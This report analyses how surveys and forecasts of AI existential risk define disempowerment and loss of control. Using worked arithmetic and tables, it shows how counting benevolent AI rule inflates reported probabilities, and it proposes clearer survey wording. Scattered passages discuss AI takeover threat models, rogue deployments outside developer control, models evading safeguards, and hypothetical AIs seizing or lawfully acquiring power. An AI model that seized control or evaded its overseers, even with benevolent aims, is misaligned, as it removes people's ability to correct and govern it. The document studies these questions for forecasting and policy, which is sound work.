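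METR's verdict becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, because it relies on the model's inability to do much damage. A verdict based on the model's good values might also apply to a more capable successor with the same values. METR has relied on limited capabilities before. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on later evidence that the model couldn't do the work in key fields.

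Anthropic shared much more private data with METR for the November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This threshold is far above California's, but a society could still recover completely from harm on that scale. A benevolent AI that took over without killing anyone or damaging the economy would cause no severe harm by this definition.

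METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's permission or control. The assessment covers February 16 to March 16. A rogue deployment could happen while every government stayed in power, and the developer might regain control the next day.

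### Why a "low" rating can't be compared with 5% or 25%

AI Impacts' median of 5% and the 25% from the Summit on Existential Security are estimates about humanity's future, whichever developer's AI is involved. The company ratings concern particular models over a few months and whether anyone would catch them misbehaving. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic made this limit explicit in the report by clarifying that some passages concerned only failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

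The difference in time frame alone is enough to reconcile a "low" rating with a high survey answer. The summit's question covered the roughly 74 years to 2100, or 148 half-years. If the risk were the same in each half-year, a 25% total would imply

1 − 0.75^(1/148) ≈ 0.2% per half-year

Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the probability for the period between one report and the next would be about 0.2% or less, which many people would call low. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from much more capable systems would assign even less to the models of July 2026. A summit attendee could therefore answer 25% and still fully agree with METR's review.

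Treating a high rating as evidence of coming disempowerment would be just as wrong, because an AI incident that injures 51 people or causes $1 billion of damage may be very likely over several decades. Someone could put the chance of such an incident at 90% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 1%.

### The case for defining loss of control without values

Regulators need something they can observe. Engineers can test whether a model stops when told to, and investigators can check whether it did something unauthorized. But nobody can currently test whether people would be glad, after long reflection, that an AI had taken charge of their civilization.

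Reporting deadlines make this more pressing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. These incidents include a loss of control that injures people and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. In 15 days, a company can establish that its model evaded a safeguard, but not that the model will never be brought back under control or that its values would ruin the future.

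Officials who wait to judge an uncontrollable AI's values may also be unable to do anything by the time they know it is governing badly. They can later correct the mistake of treating a kind AI as dangerous, as long as they are still in charge. Bostrom's argument for keeping the ability to recognize value and steer towards it supports the same caution.

A definition that leaves out values is probably also easier to negotiate. The countries behind the international report disagree about religion, democracy and individual freedom, so they would struggle to agree on which futures waste humanity's potential. They can still agree that an AI nobody can stop deserves attention.

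These are good reasons to use control-based definitions for warnings and safety rules, but weaker reasons to use them for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The estimate would include benevolent AI rule, which not everyone considers a catastrophe.

The definitions also largely leave out permanent rule by a few people through obedient AI. Anthropic's February report partly covers this danger, but under automated research rather than in its rating for sabotage. It warns that faster progress under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries.

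Checking models one at a time could also miss the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose every AI in an economy has a working off switch, but the economy depends on the AIs so heavily that turning them off would do too much damage. Each model would pass a shutdown test, even though people could no longer change how the economy runs.

Officials could also raise false alarms by applying "loss of control" to any model that briefly ignores an instruction, and the public may then stop taking the phrase seriously. California's threshold guards against this by requiring large-scale harm before a risk counts as catastrophic, but this also excludes a peaceful takeover that nobody can reverse.

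## How much the ambiguity changes the reported probabilities

The table applies the main questions to the five test outcomes. It assumes that misaligned AI causes the extinction in outcome 1, that the other outcomes leave millions of people alive in a prosperous economy, and that self-government isn't most of what matters. "Unclear" means that the question's wording leaves the answer open or that the answer depends on something the outcome doesn't specify, such as what the rulers value.

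| Question | 1. Extinction | 2. Misaligned takeover with survivors | 3. Benevolent AI rule | 4. Chosen handover | 5. Rule by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or disempowerment, any cause | Counts | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Impacts: "extremely bad" long-run impact | Counts | Unclear | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear |
| Summit on Existential Security: extinction or permanent disempowerment | Counts | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
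| Clarke and colleagues: existential catastrophe | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Unclear |
| 2022 tournament and Metaculus: fewer than 5,000 people left | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| FRI's 2023 study: existential catastrophe | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| FRI's 2023 study: AI displaces humans | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
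| Five worlds: Paperclipalypse | Counts | Unclear | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Carlsmith: Disempowerment premise | Counts | Counts | Unclear | Does not count | Does not count |
| Christiano: AI takeover | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| International AI Safety Report: loss of control | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

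Extinction is the only outcome that every question counts, and none of them clearly counts permanent rule by a few people.

Only two definitions in the table clearly include benevolent AI rule, and neither comes with a probability. FRI asked for a date by which AI would displace humans, and the international report only defines a danger. Uncertainty about whether benevolent AI rule counts therefore mainly affects the two surveys that ask about extinction or disempowerment together. The questions about population and output instead leave out bad takeovers. Greenblatt thought FRI's definition covered only a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from takeover.

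The last row can be right about extinction, even though nobody would be left to lose control of anything. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that "no clear path to regaining control" could literally describe an AI that has killed everyone who might regain it. Even "loss of control" can be a value-based term, since the playbook's "strict" category covers only events that cause the greatest damage or suffering and can't be contained, which would exclude benevolent AI rule.

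### The arithmetic

Let E be the probability of extinction, B the probability of permanent disempowerment that is bad, and G the probability of permanent AI rule that is good, whether or not people chose it. The three outcomes are mutually exclusive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, which it describes as a permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the means to restore it. That description doesn't distinguish bad disempowerment (B) from good AI rule (G).

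Someone with the value-based reading reports E + B, and someone with the control-based reading reports E + B + G. If a share r of respondents has the control-based reading, and people's beliefs don't vary with how they read the question, the survey's mean is

(1 − r)(E + B) + r(E + B + G) = E + B + rG

Suppose every respondent assigns 8% to E, 12% to B and 20% to G. If they all read the question the value-based way, the mean answer is 20%. If they all read it the control-based way, the mean is 40%. If half read it each way, the mean is 30%, even though no respondent gave that answer.

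The 30% mean alone doesn't determine E + B, G or the share of respondents who had the control-based reading. The mean would be 30% if E + B were 20%, G were 50% and a fifth of respondents had that reading. It would also be 30% if E + B were 10%, G were 40% and half of them had it, or if E + B were 30% and nobody had it. A larger sample would only measure the mean more precisely.

The mean still sets an upper limit on the average probability of bad outcomes (E + B). Counting G can only raise an answer, so the mean lies between the average of E + B and the average of E + B + G, even if respondents' beliefs vary with how they read the question. If the survey mean is 30%, respondents put bad outcomes at 30% or less on average. A separate question about extinction would give a lower limit. If its mean was 8%, the average for bad outcomes would be somewhere from 8% to 30%.

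Knowing r would narrow this further. Since G can't be more than 1 − (E + B), a mean of M implies

E + B ≥ (M − r) / (1 − r)

If the mean is 30% and r is 20%, respondents must give bad outcomes an average probability of at least 12.5%. Once r reaches 30%, the lower limit is zero, although reaching it would require every respondent to be certain of good AI rule. If we assume that respondents with either reading give good AI rule no more than 20% on average, we can subtract at most 20 points times r from the mean, which is usually a much more useful limit.

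In the example, where everyone has the same beliefs, the median is 20% if fewer than half of respondents have the control-based reading and 40% if more than half do. When beliefs differ, the median also depends on which respondents have which reading. For example, suppose ten respondents' value-based answers would be 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 12.8%. If three of them instead have the control-based reading and each add 30 percentage points for good AI rule, the mean rises to 21.8% whichever three they are. The median stays at 5% if they are the three most worried respondents but rises to 25% if they are the three least worried.

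The stable 5% median in AI Impacts' surveys offers some protection against the ambiguity, but only if most respondents who count any loss of human control as disempowerment would have given high answers anyway. That may not be the case, because the least worried respondents could easily be the ones who expect AI to rule well.

### Who is affected most

For one person, the choice of reading changes the answer by G. These three invented forecasters have very different expectations.

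| What the forecaster expects | E | B | G | Value-based answer | Control-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will stay in charge | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| AI will take over and be hostile | 40% | 35% | 3% | 75% | 78% |
| Aligned AI will end up in charge | 3% | 5% | 60% | 8% | 68% |

The first two respondents' answers barely depend on what "disempowerment" means. The third respondent is optimistic about AI but, on the control-based reading, gives nearly the same answer as the second, who expects a disaster.

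An audience at Harvard probably resembled the second forecaster. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. People who had come to accept the claim in the book's title would give good AI rule very little probability, so clarifying the wording would change their answers little. (The question's "unimpeded" condition is a separate matter.)

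AI researchers' views are harder to determine. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. That suggests many researchers don't expect AI to seize control, at least in the next couple of decades, but good AI rule could also come about if people hand over control. In the same survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nobody asked them who would be in charge in the good outcomes, which one would need to know to estimate G.

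The ambiguity could also make a survey repeated over several years understate progress in alignment. Suppose a breakthrough in alignment convinces everyone in the worked example to move 10 percentage points of probability from bad disempowerment to good AI rule. The value-based answer falls from 20% to 10%, while the control-based answer stays at 40%. If half of respondents use each reading, the mean falls from 30% to 25%, half the drop that would appear if everyone used the value-based reading.

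### Testing this on published numbers

The five-worlds forecasts are the best available test because they list good AI rule separately. The figures below count Singularia as G and Paperclipalypse (extinction or something similar) as E + B. They leave out AI-Dystopia, in which AI remains a tool.

| Forecast | Paperclipalypse (value-based answer) | Singularia | Sum (control-based answer) | Mean if half have each reading |
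|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, first market, December 2025 | 7% | 38% | 45% | 26% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 16.5% | 20% | 36.5% | 26.5% |
| Manifold, second market, May 2025 | 30% | 19% | 49% | 39.5% |

The control-based probability is more than six times the value-based one in the first market, about twice as high on Metaculus and 1.6 times as high in the second market. The three forecasts are fairly close on whether AI will end up in charge (36.5% to 49%) but differ much more on whether that would be a disaster (7% to 30%). If forecasters in the first market and on Metaculus had answered an ambiguous survey question, with half of each group taking each reading, the two groups' means would have been almost identical, although one group's probability of extinction is more than twice the other's.

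The exact prices don't mean much, because the markets are thin (77 and 69 traders) and the two on Manifold ended up far apart despite describing the options in nearly the same words. Still, the markets make it hard to argue that G is too small to matter in general.

FRI's 2023 study provides a second test. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, so a participant with the group's median answers would have given a probability of at least 50% on a question based only on control. That is at least two and a half times the 20% for existential catastrophe, although part of the difference comes from hostile takeovers that FRI's definition omits.

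Among people who expect no takeover, the ambiguity is small in percentage points but can be huge as a ratio. The skeptics' median date for displacement was 2450, so most of them expected people to be in charge in 2100. Their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was only 0.12%. If a skeptic with that forecast also gave a 5% chance to AI being in charge by then, their control-based answer would be about 40 times as high as their value-based one. This matters for any claim about how many times more worried one group is than another.

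Carlsmith's estimates are at the other extreme. Because of his 95% for the Catastrophe premise, the two readings differ by only 0.3 points.

A survey of security professionals also suggests that people can expect to lose control without being sure of disaster. In an interview about the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. She described only "a sizable minority" as fearing that humans would lose control of the future, with potentially very harmful consequences. This is weak evidence about G, because some respondents may have been thinking of a drone or a software agent that acts without supervision, which is very different from permanent AI rule.

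For AI Impacts' any-cause question, we can only calculate what different assumptions would imply. In the table, the average probability of bad outcomes is the 2023 mean of 16.2% minus rG.

| Share with the control-based reading | G = 10% | G = 20% | G = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| 25% | 13.7% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

The mean for an "extremely bad" impact was 9%, close to the table's figure for a quarter of respondents and a G of 30%. Many other combinations would fit about as well, and the answer format may explain much of the gap between the two questions. The table's bottom right corner is hard to believe, since it would mean that researchers see almost no danger except from kind rulers. But the moderate assumptions in the middle reduce the mean by about a third.

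Differences in reading probably don't explain most of the disagreement among researchers. If everyone had the same beliefs, with G at 20% and half of respondents on each reading, the standard deviation of their answers would be

G × √(r(1 − r)) = 20 × 0.5 = 10 points

The actual standard deviation was 23 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the reading would account for 10²/23², or about 19%, of the variance. It would account for all of the variance only if G were 46%. Most of the spread must have other sources, presumably including real disagreement about AI.

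### The missing experiment

A survey could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the disempowerment clause, but no such experiment appears to have been published. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its question, but all three contain the same clause. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* set out to check whether Americans give different estimates when asked if humanity will "go extinct" or "be wiped out". Both phrases mean extinction, so the comparison can't show how people understand disempowerment.

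Three groups would be enough. One would get the usual wording, one would be told to leave out futures that go well under AI rule, and one would be told to include them. If U, V and C are the three means in that order, then V estimates E + B, C − V estimates G, and

r = (U − V) / (C − V)

In the worked example this is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Even two groups would be useful. If AI Impacts had told half of its 1,321 any-cause respondents to leave out good futures, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would have been about 1.3 points. That is small enough to reliably detect an effect of about 3.5 points, which is smaller than most of the reductions in the table above.

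In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' any-cause question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers.

The models could agree on a number and still interpret the question differently. One model could reach 10% by counting only bad outcomes, and another by giving bad outcomes and good AI rule 5% each. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four dangers: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI. The models chose rogue AI in 88% of answers. None of the four fits a benevolent ruler well, so the list may have steered the models towards the value-based reading.

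Kauk suggests varying the wording as one of the next steps. This would be quick, since the original study collected all its answers in a day, but it would be a poor substitute for asking researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, so they were probably repeating human estimates to some extent, along with any ambiguity in them.

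### Percentages and odds

Other features of a question can change the reported probabilities far more than the definition of disempowerment does. The most extreme example is a survey of the public that FRI ran to compare with its 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the survey website Prolific, for the probability of human extinction by 2100.

In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning during one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). FRI then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

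| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

FRI changed both the format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show what either change would do alone. The examples seem to have mattered a lot. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Those people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

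Asking for a percentage also tends to push answers upward, because few people think of writing 0.00001%. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of how loosely people use percentages. When asked in an interview about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and then put it at about 15%.

According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express the same mild worry as a percentage and as odds might therefore give a lower probability in odds. That could explain a small part of the drop, but hardly a factor of 750,000.

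Dividing the AI researchers' 5% by a similar factor would be a mistake. Grace and colleagues accept that the effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, but think expertise and training in mathematics might reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, which makes a large drop in their estimates less likely. When Karger gave the interview, FRI hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

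Smaller effects are common too. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a certain probability, and the other half for its probability by a certain year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34, a factor of two, which is also the gap between the two readings in the worked example. Naming "human inability to control" AI also raised AI Impacts' mean when it should have lowered it. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American gave extinction from AI by 2100 about a 15% chance, compared with 2% in FRI's sample of graduates. The samples differ, so wording may not be responsible, and neither survey asked about disempowerment.

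An ambiguity that changes a mean from 20% to 30% has a smaller effect than these, but it is a different kind of problem. A bad format distorts the probability people give for an event, and researchers can look for a better format by testing several on events with known frequencies, as FRI planned to do. The ambiguity about disempowerment makes it unclear which event people are estimating. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have to guess which event was meant, and readers could then misunderstand an accurate answer.

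### How "disempowerment" disappears from the reports

Readers usually see these numbers in a news story, after someone has shortened the question. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives AI Impacts' full wording in a table but introduces the three versions as "similar questions about human extinction". The headlines of January 2024 were about AI wiping out humanity, even though the estimates might have included outcomes in which a benevolent AI rules and people survive.

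Interviewers can cause the same confusion by asking only about extinction. Khan's 15% was for extinction alone, so it isn't comparable with a P(doom) that also covers permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the term generally covers all three. An official who gives extinction a 15% chance could have a much higher P(doom) than a researcher who reports 15% for all three combined.

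Researchers' own summaries can leave out more than one part of the question they asked. In their abstract, Kestin and Soares first describe their question as about extinction or severe disempowerment "resulting from unimpeded AI development". In the next sentence, they give the 70% as the probability of "existential risk from advanced AI". A journalist who quoted only that sentence would leave out both the disempowerment and the assumption that AI development is unimpeded.

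In the worked example, a headline that gave the 30% mean as the chance of extinction would overstate respondents' actual estimate of 8% almost fourfold. Of the extra 22 points, 12 are disempowerment that everyone surveyed considers bad, and the other 10 come from the half who also counted AI rule that turns out well. The two parts need different corrections, because leaving out the 12 points would hide a danger that respondents take seriously, while including the 10 makes some of them sound afraid of a future they might welcome.

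## Proposed wordings that separate loss of control from loss of value

Most of the proposed wordings come from arguments on internet forums, so they are rougher than finished survey questions. Each separates some of the ideas that "disempowerment" combines, but not others.

### Greenblatt's two clauses

After objecting that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe missed most bad takeovers, Ryan Greenblatt suggested criteria for a replacement. His power clause requires AIs to be so firmly in control that they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. His successor clause requires that either nobody intended the AIs to be humanity's successors, or somebody did but the AIs are badly misaligned. They would count as badly misaligned if, for example, the group that appointed them would later think it would have been much better to appoint better-aligned AIs or keep control.

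| Outcome | Power clause | Successor clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Misaligned takeover with human survivors | Met | Met, since nobody intended these AIs as successors | Counts |
| 3. Benevolent AI rule without consent | Met | Met, for the same reason | Counts |
| 4. Chosen handover | Met | Not met, unless the people who chose the AIs would regret it | Does not count |
| 5. Rule by a few people through obedient AI | Not met, since people control the AIs | Does not apply | Does not count |

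These criteria fix the main problem with counting deaths or economic output, which is that those measures can miss a takeover that everyone survives in a booming economy. They also sensibly exclude voluntary handovers of power from what counts as a disaster.

But under Greenblatt's criteria, AI rule counts even if the AI is benevolent and governs well. He may not have intended this, since the AIs in his own scenarios don't represent the interests of the people they replace. As written, though, the criteria make value matter only when somebody appointed the AIs, so a forecast based on them would not be the probability of a ruined future.

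The power clause also relies heavily on the words "in control". A nuclear-armed country could kill most people in a small neighboring country without governing it, so the ability to kill people isn't enough to show who rules them. The successor clause depends on who appointed the successors. If a dictator named AI heirs and was happy with them, the outcome would not count, even if nobody else had agreed. Those who appointed the AIs might also be dead before anyone asked whether they regretted it, or the AIs might have persuaded them not to. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that the criteria had to be so complex.

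He later used a different criterion. Explaining what he meant by a roughly 40% chance of misaligned AI takeover, he said that the AIs must gain their resources in ways that people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate. These ways need not be violent. AIs could capture governments by methods that citizens and leaders would strongly object to if they understood them. But he doesn't call it a takeover if misaligned AIs end up with everything through trade. In his example, people knowingly build misaligned AIs and have to pay them wages. The AIs form a cartel to keep competition from lowering those wages, and they eventually own most of the world's resources.

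Under the two original clauses, this outcome would probably count, because the AIs end up in control and nobody intended them as successors. The change matters little to Greenblatt's own estimate, because he doesn't expect humans to lose power to AIs they didn't appoint unless there is a misaligned takeover. The change could matter a great deal to someone who expects the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

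### Nesov's three levels

Vladimir Nesov, who has written many forum posts about permanent disempowerment, objected to Greenblatt's test of legitimacy. He argued that AIs far more capable than people could arrange for every trade to be legal and every successor to be properly appointed, and still leave people with almost nothing. He would instead look at what individual humans have in the end.

Nesov sorts futures into extinction, disempowerment and eutopia, where the future keeps nearly all its potential. In eutopia, people can become as capable and influential as the most advanced AIs if they want to, and they direct their own growth and have the resources for it. In permanent disempowerment, they survive but never get that chance. Benevolent AI rule usually counts as disempowerment even if people live comfortably, because permanent rule by an AI limits their influence even if they can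 grow in every other way.

Nesov puts extinction at 15–30% and thinks that perhaps 90% of the remaining probability is permanent disempowerment, the middle level. That comes to 63–77% for disempowerment and only 7–9% for eutopia. Nesov's P(doom) is therefore 15–30% if "doom" means only extinction, but above 90% if it also includes disempowerment.

One reader replied that it would seem like a good outcome if humans got the solar system and AI got everything else within reach. Nesov answered that getting one star out of 4 billion galaxies clearly fits Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly all its potential. Yet many people don't consider such a future doom. Nesov suspects that some optimists with a P(doom) of 10–20% would have to put existential catastrophe at 90% or more under Bostrom's definition.

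Another commenter argued that much less than all of the available resources would be enough, because welfare will require very little of them. This commenter cares more about guarantees for people who already exist than about creating more happy people later. They wouldn't see a tragic loss of potential if 90% of the galaxy served the AIs' own alien purposes and 10% went to human flourishing, even if ten times as many happy people could have lived. Bensinger, by contrast, would call the loss of 10% of the reachable galaxies an existential catastrophe. No definition of control will settle this disagreement, because it is about how much the lost resources matter, and the two already agree on who would hold them.

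The commenter also doubted that the middle level is likely, because AIs would have to care enough about people not to kill them, but not enough to respect their wishes for long lives or a share of the universe. Nesov expects exactly this from AIs that are about as well aligned with humans as humans are with each other. In Nesov's view, such AIs wouldn't give people even 1% of the future just for having been there first.

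Using three levels prevents anyone from reporting disempowerment as extinction, and it requires forecasters to state which level includes comfortable survival. But the middle level still includes both miserable captives and people who love their lives. The three levels also barely cover permanent rule by a few people, who might each own galaxies while everyone else owns nothing.

### Barnett's test case

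The AI researcher Matthew Barnett put a harder case to Carlsmith, in which AIs have full legal rights and have joined human society. Humans thrive, but the AIs gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status. These AIs are sentient, most of them have alien goals, and most humans regard them as people. Many humans also move their minds onto computers, and often stop calling themselves human. Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover, whether the AIs were aligned, whether humans were disempowered, and whether any of it was bad.

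Carlsmith replied that Barnett had left out two facts, one of which is how much power the uploaded humans have. Carlsmith defines an AI takeover as any scenario in which AIs that aren't directly descended from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. By this definition, there has been no takeover if uploaded humans hold most of the power or resources, but if other AIs do, they have taken over and humans have been disempowered, even though everybody obeyed the law.

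The other missing fact is how much value the AIs' strange goals produce. Carlsmith calls a takeover bad if the AIs strongly violated human norms of cooperation, for instance through violence or lawbreaking, or if the future ends up with very little value. Barnett's AIs broke no laws, so only the value of the future is in doubt. Carlsmith would say the takeover was not bad and the AIs were aligned if that value is high, but would call the takeover bad and the AIs misaligned if it is extremely low.

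In Carlsmith's reply, "takeover" and "disempowered" depend on who has power, while "aligned" and "bad" depend on how the future turns out. He uses "aligned" in an unusual way, mostly to mean that an AI doesn't in fact seek power in problematic ways. If an aligned AI has to share the values of the people it serves, Barnett's AIs aren't aligned in either version, because most of their goals are alien.

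Carlsmith also suggested separate names for the two types of bad takeover, "uncooperative" and "bad-future", a distinction survey writers could use. If a benevolent AI seizes power by force, the takeover is uncooperative but the future is good. AIs could also take over cooperatively and still produce a bad future, for example by lawfully buying up the galaxy and filling it with things nobody values. Carlsmith usually groups the two types together because he wants to avoid both. A survey that did the same would include takeovers by benevolent AIs, and readers might mistake the result for the probability of a ruined future.

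Barnett's case pushed Carlsmith towards counting only uncooperative takeovers. That criterion would be easier to check, since investigators can find out whether an AI broke the law without judging the value of the future. But a question written that way would miss a case in which AIs wasted the future without breaking the law. Carlsmith's definition also doesn't solve another problem raised by Barnett's scenario, which is that people who kept their bodies might have no more influence in a world run by uploaded humans than they would under any other AI.

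### Questions that a panel settles

Even a vague question can have a checkable answer if its writer chooses in advance whose opinion will settle it. FRI does this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey about AI's progress and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts. In one question, FRI gave panelists long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Real progress won't match any of them exactly, since an AI might write prize-winning novels while robots still have trouble washing dishes.

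FRI therefore plans to survey the panel in December 2030 on which scenario fits best. Forecasters now predict what percentage of panelists will choose each one. The survey results will resolve the question, whereas a Metaculus resolution council tries to establish what happened. This is close to reciprocal scoring, the method Karger and colleagues favored in 2022, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. FRI left another vague question, about AI's place among history's great technologies, unresolved because it was "inherently subjective".

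A panel could make questions about disempowerment much easier to write, because their writers would not need a measurable substitute for power. But using a panel can also go wrong, as an argument about the 2030 question shows.

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. In November 2025, readers pointed out that FRI had asked for something else. They distinguished three quantities:

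- the probability that progress will be rapid;
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice;
- the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid".

FRI had asked for the percentage of panelists and reported it as the probability of rapid progress. One critic used an example to show that even the first two can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

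0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

The percentage of panelists is a share of people, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. One participating superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and the critic suspected that many others had too.

FRI's researchers chose their wording because they wanted a question they could eventually score, so that they could learn who forecasts well. Karger also argued that separating people's own views from their predictions about their peers is useful. A panelist who would call any future "rapid" might still predict the other panelists' answers accurately. The critic replied that a single answer can't separate the two. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognize it, or might think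 the panelists will answer at random.

By early December, FRI had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the main findings, and the critic agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. The critic suggested asking people directly for their own probability and then adding a question about the panel, since only the panel question can be scored.

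FRI did ask for probabilities in a separate survey launched in October 2025. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked how likely each scenario was to be a panel's most common choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, leaves out the panel when it reports the economists' average for the moderate scenario, giving a 47% probability that it "would most closely match the world in 2030".

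The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that is a better model for questions about disempowerment. FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, using a definition FRI gave them. The AI must be commercially available and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert answered 80%.

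Without such a definition, a panel would only move the ambiguity from the forecasters to the judges. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a benevolent AI will be in charge by 2050 and that 30% of panelists would call this disempowerment. The forecaster should answer 30% if asked what share of the panel will say that humanity has been disempowered, 0% if asked for the probability that a majority will say so, and 100% if asked for the probability that AI will be in control. A panel question about disempowerment therefore needs to state whether rule by a benevolent AI counts, just as a survey question does.

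The Forecasting Research Institute's latest work on catastrophe still relies mainly on deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June that defined an AI catastrophe as killing more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives this a 10% chance by 2100. One question in the survey concerns who holds power, though only among humans. Again assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, as measured by a published democracy index. This outcome falls far short of permanent rule by a few people, but the question shows that forecasters can make predictions about political power when an outside source already measures it.

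### One survey question, rewritten

AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years is a good candidate for a rewrite because it is short and already has a time limit. The version below divides it into five items, and respondents would answer each with a percentage.

| Part | Possible wording | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI is in control if AI systems make the most important decisions about civilization and people could not take that power back, even if most of them wanted to. AI that carries out the orders of people who could stop it is not in control. | 45 |
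| Extinction | How likely is it that AI advances will cause human extinction within 100 years? | 14 |
| Control | How likely is it that AI will permanently gain control within 100 years without causing human extinction? | 17 |
| Consent | If that happens, how likely is it that most adults will have knowingly agreed to it beforehand? | 17 |
| Value without consent | If AI gains control without that agreement, how likely is it that the future will lose most of its potential value, by your own standards? | 25 |
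| Value with consent | And if AI gains control with that agreement? | 8 |

With these wordings, the two forecasters who began this report, one answering 35% and the other 5%, would both put extinction at 5%, control at 30% and consent at 0%. Any remaining disagreement would be about how much of the future's value the kind ruler wastes, and readers would see it in the answers to the item about value.

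An example with more mixed expectations shows what the extra items add. Suppose a respondent also gives extinction 5% and control 30%, but gives consent 40%. They think the future would lose most of its value in 70% of cases without consent and 10% of cases with it.

| AI in control | Most value lost | Most value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Without consent | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| With consent | 1.2% | 10.8% |

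In the earlier formula, E is 5%, B is 13.8% and G is 16.2%. The same set of answers gives a value-based total of 18.8% and a control-based total of 35%.

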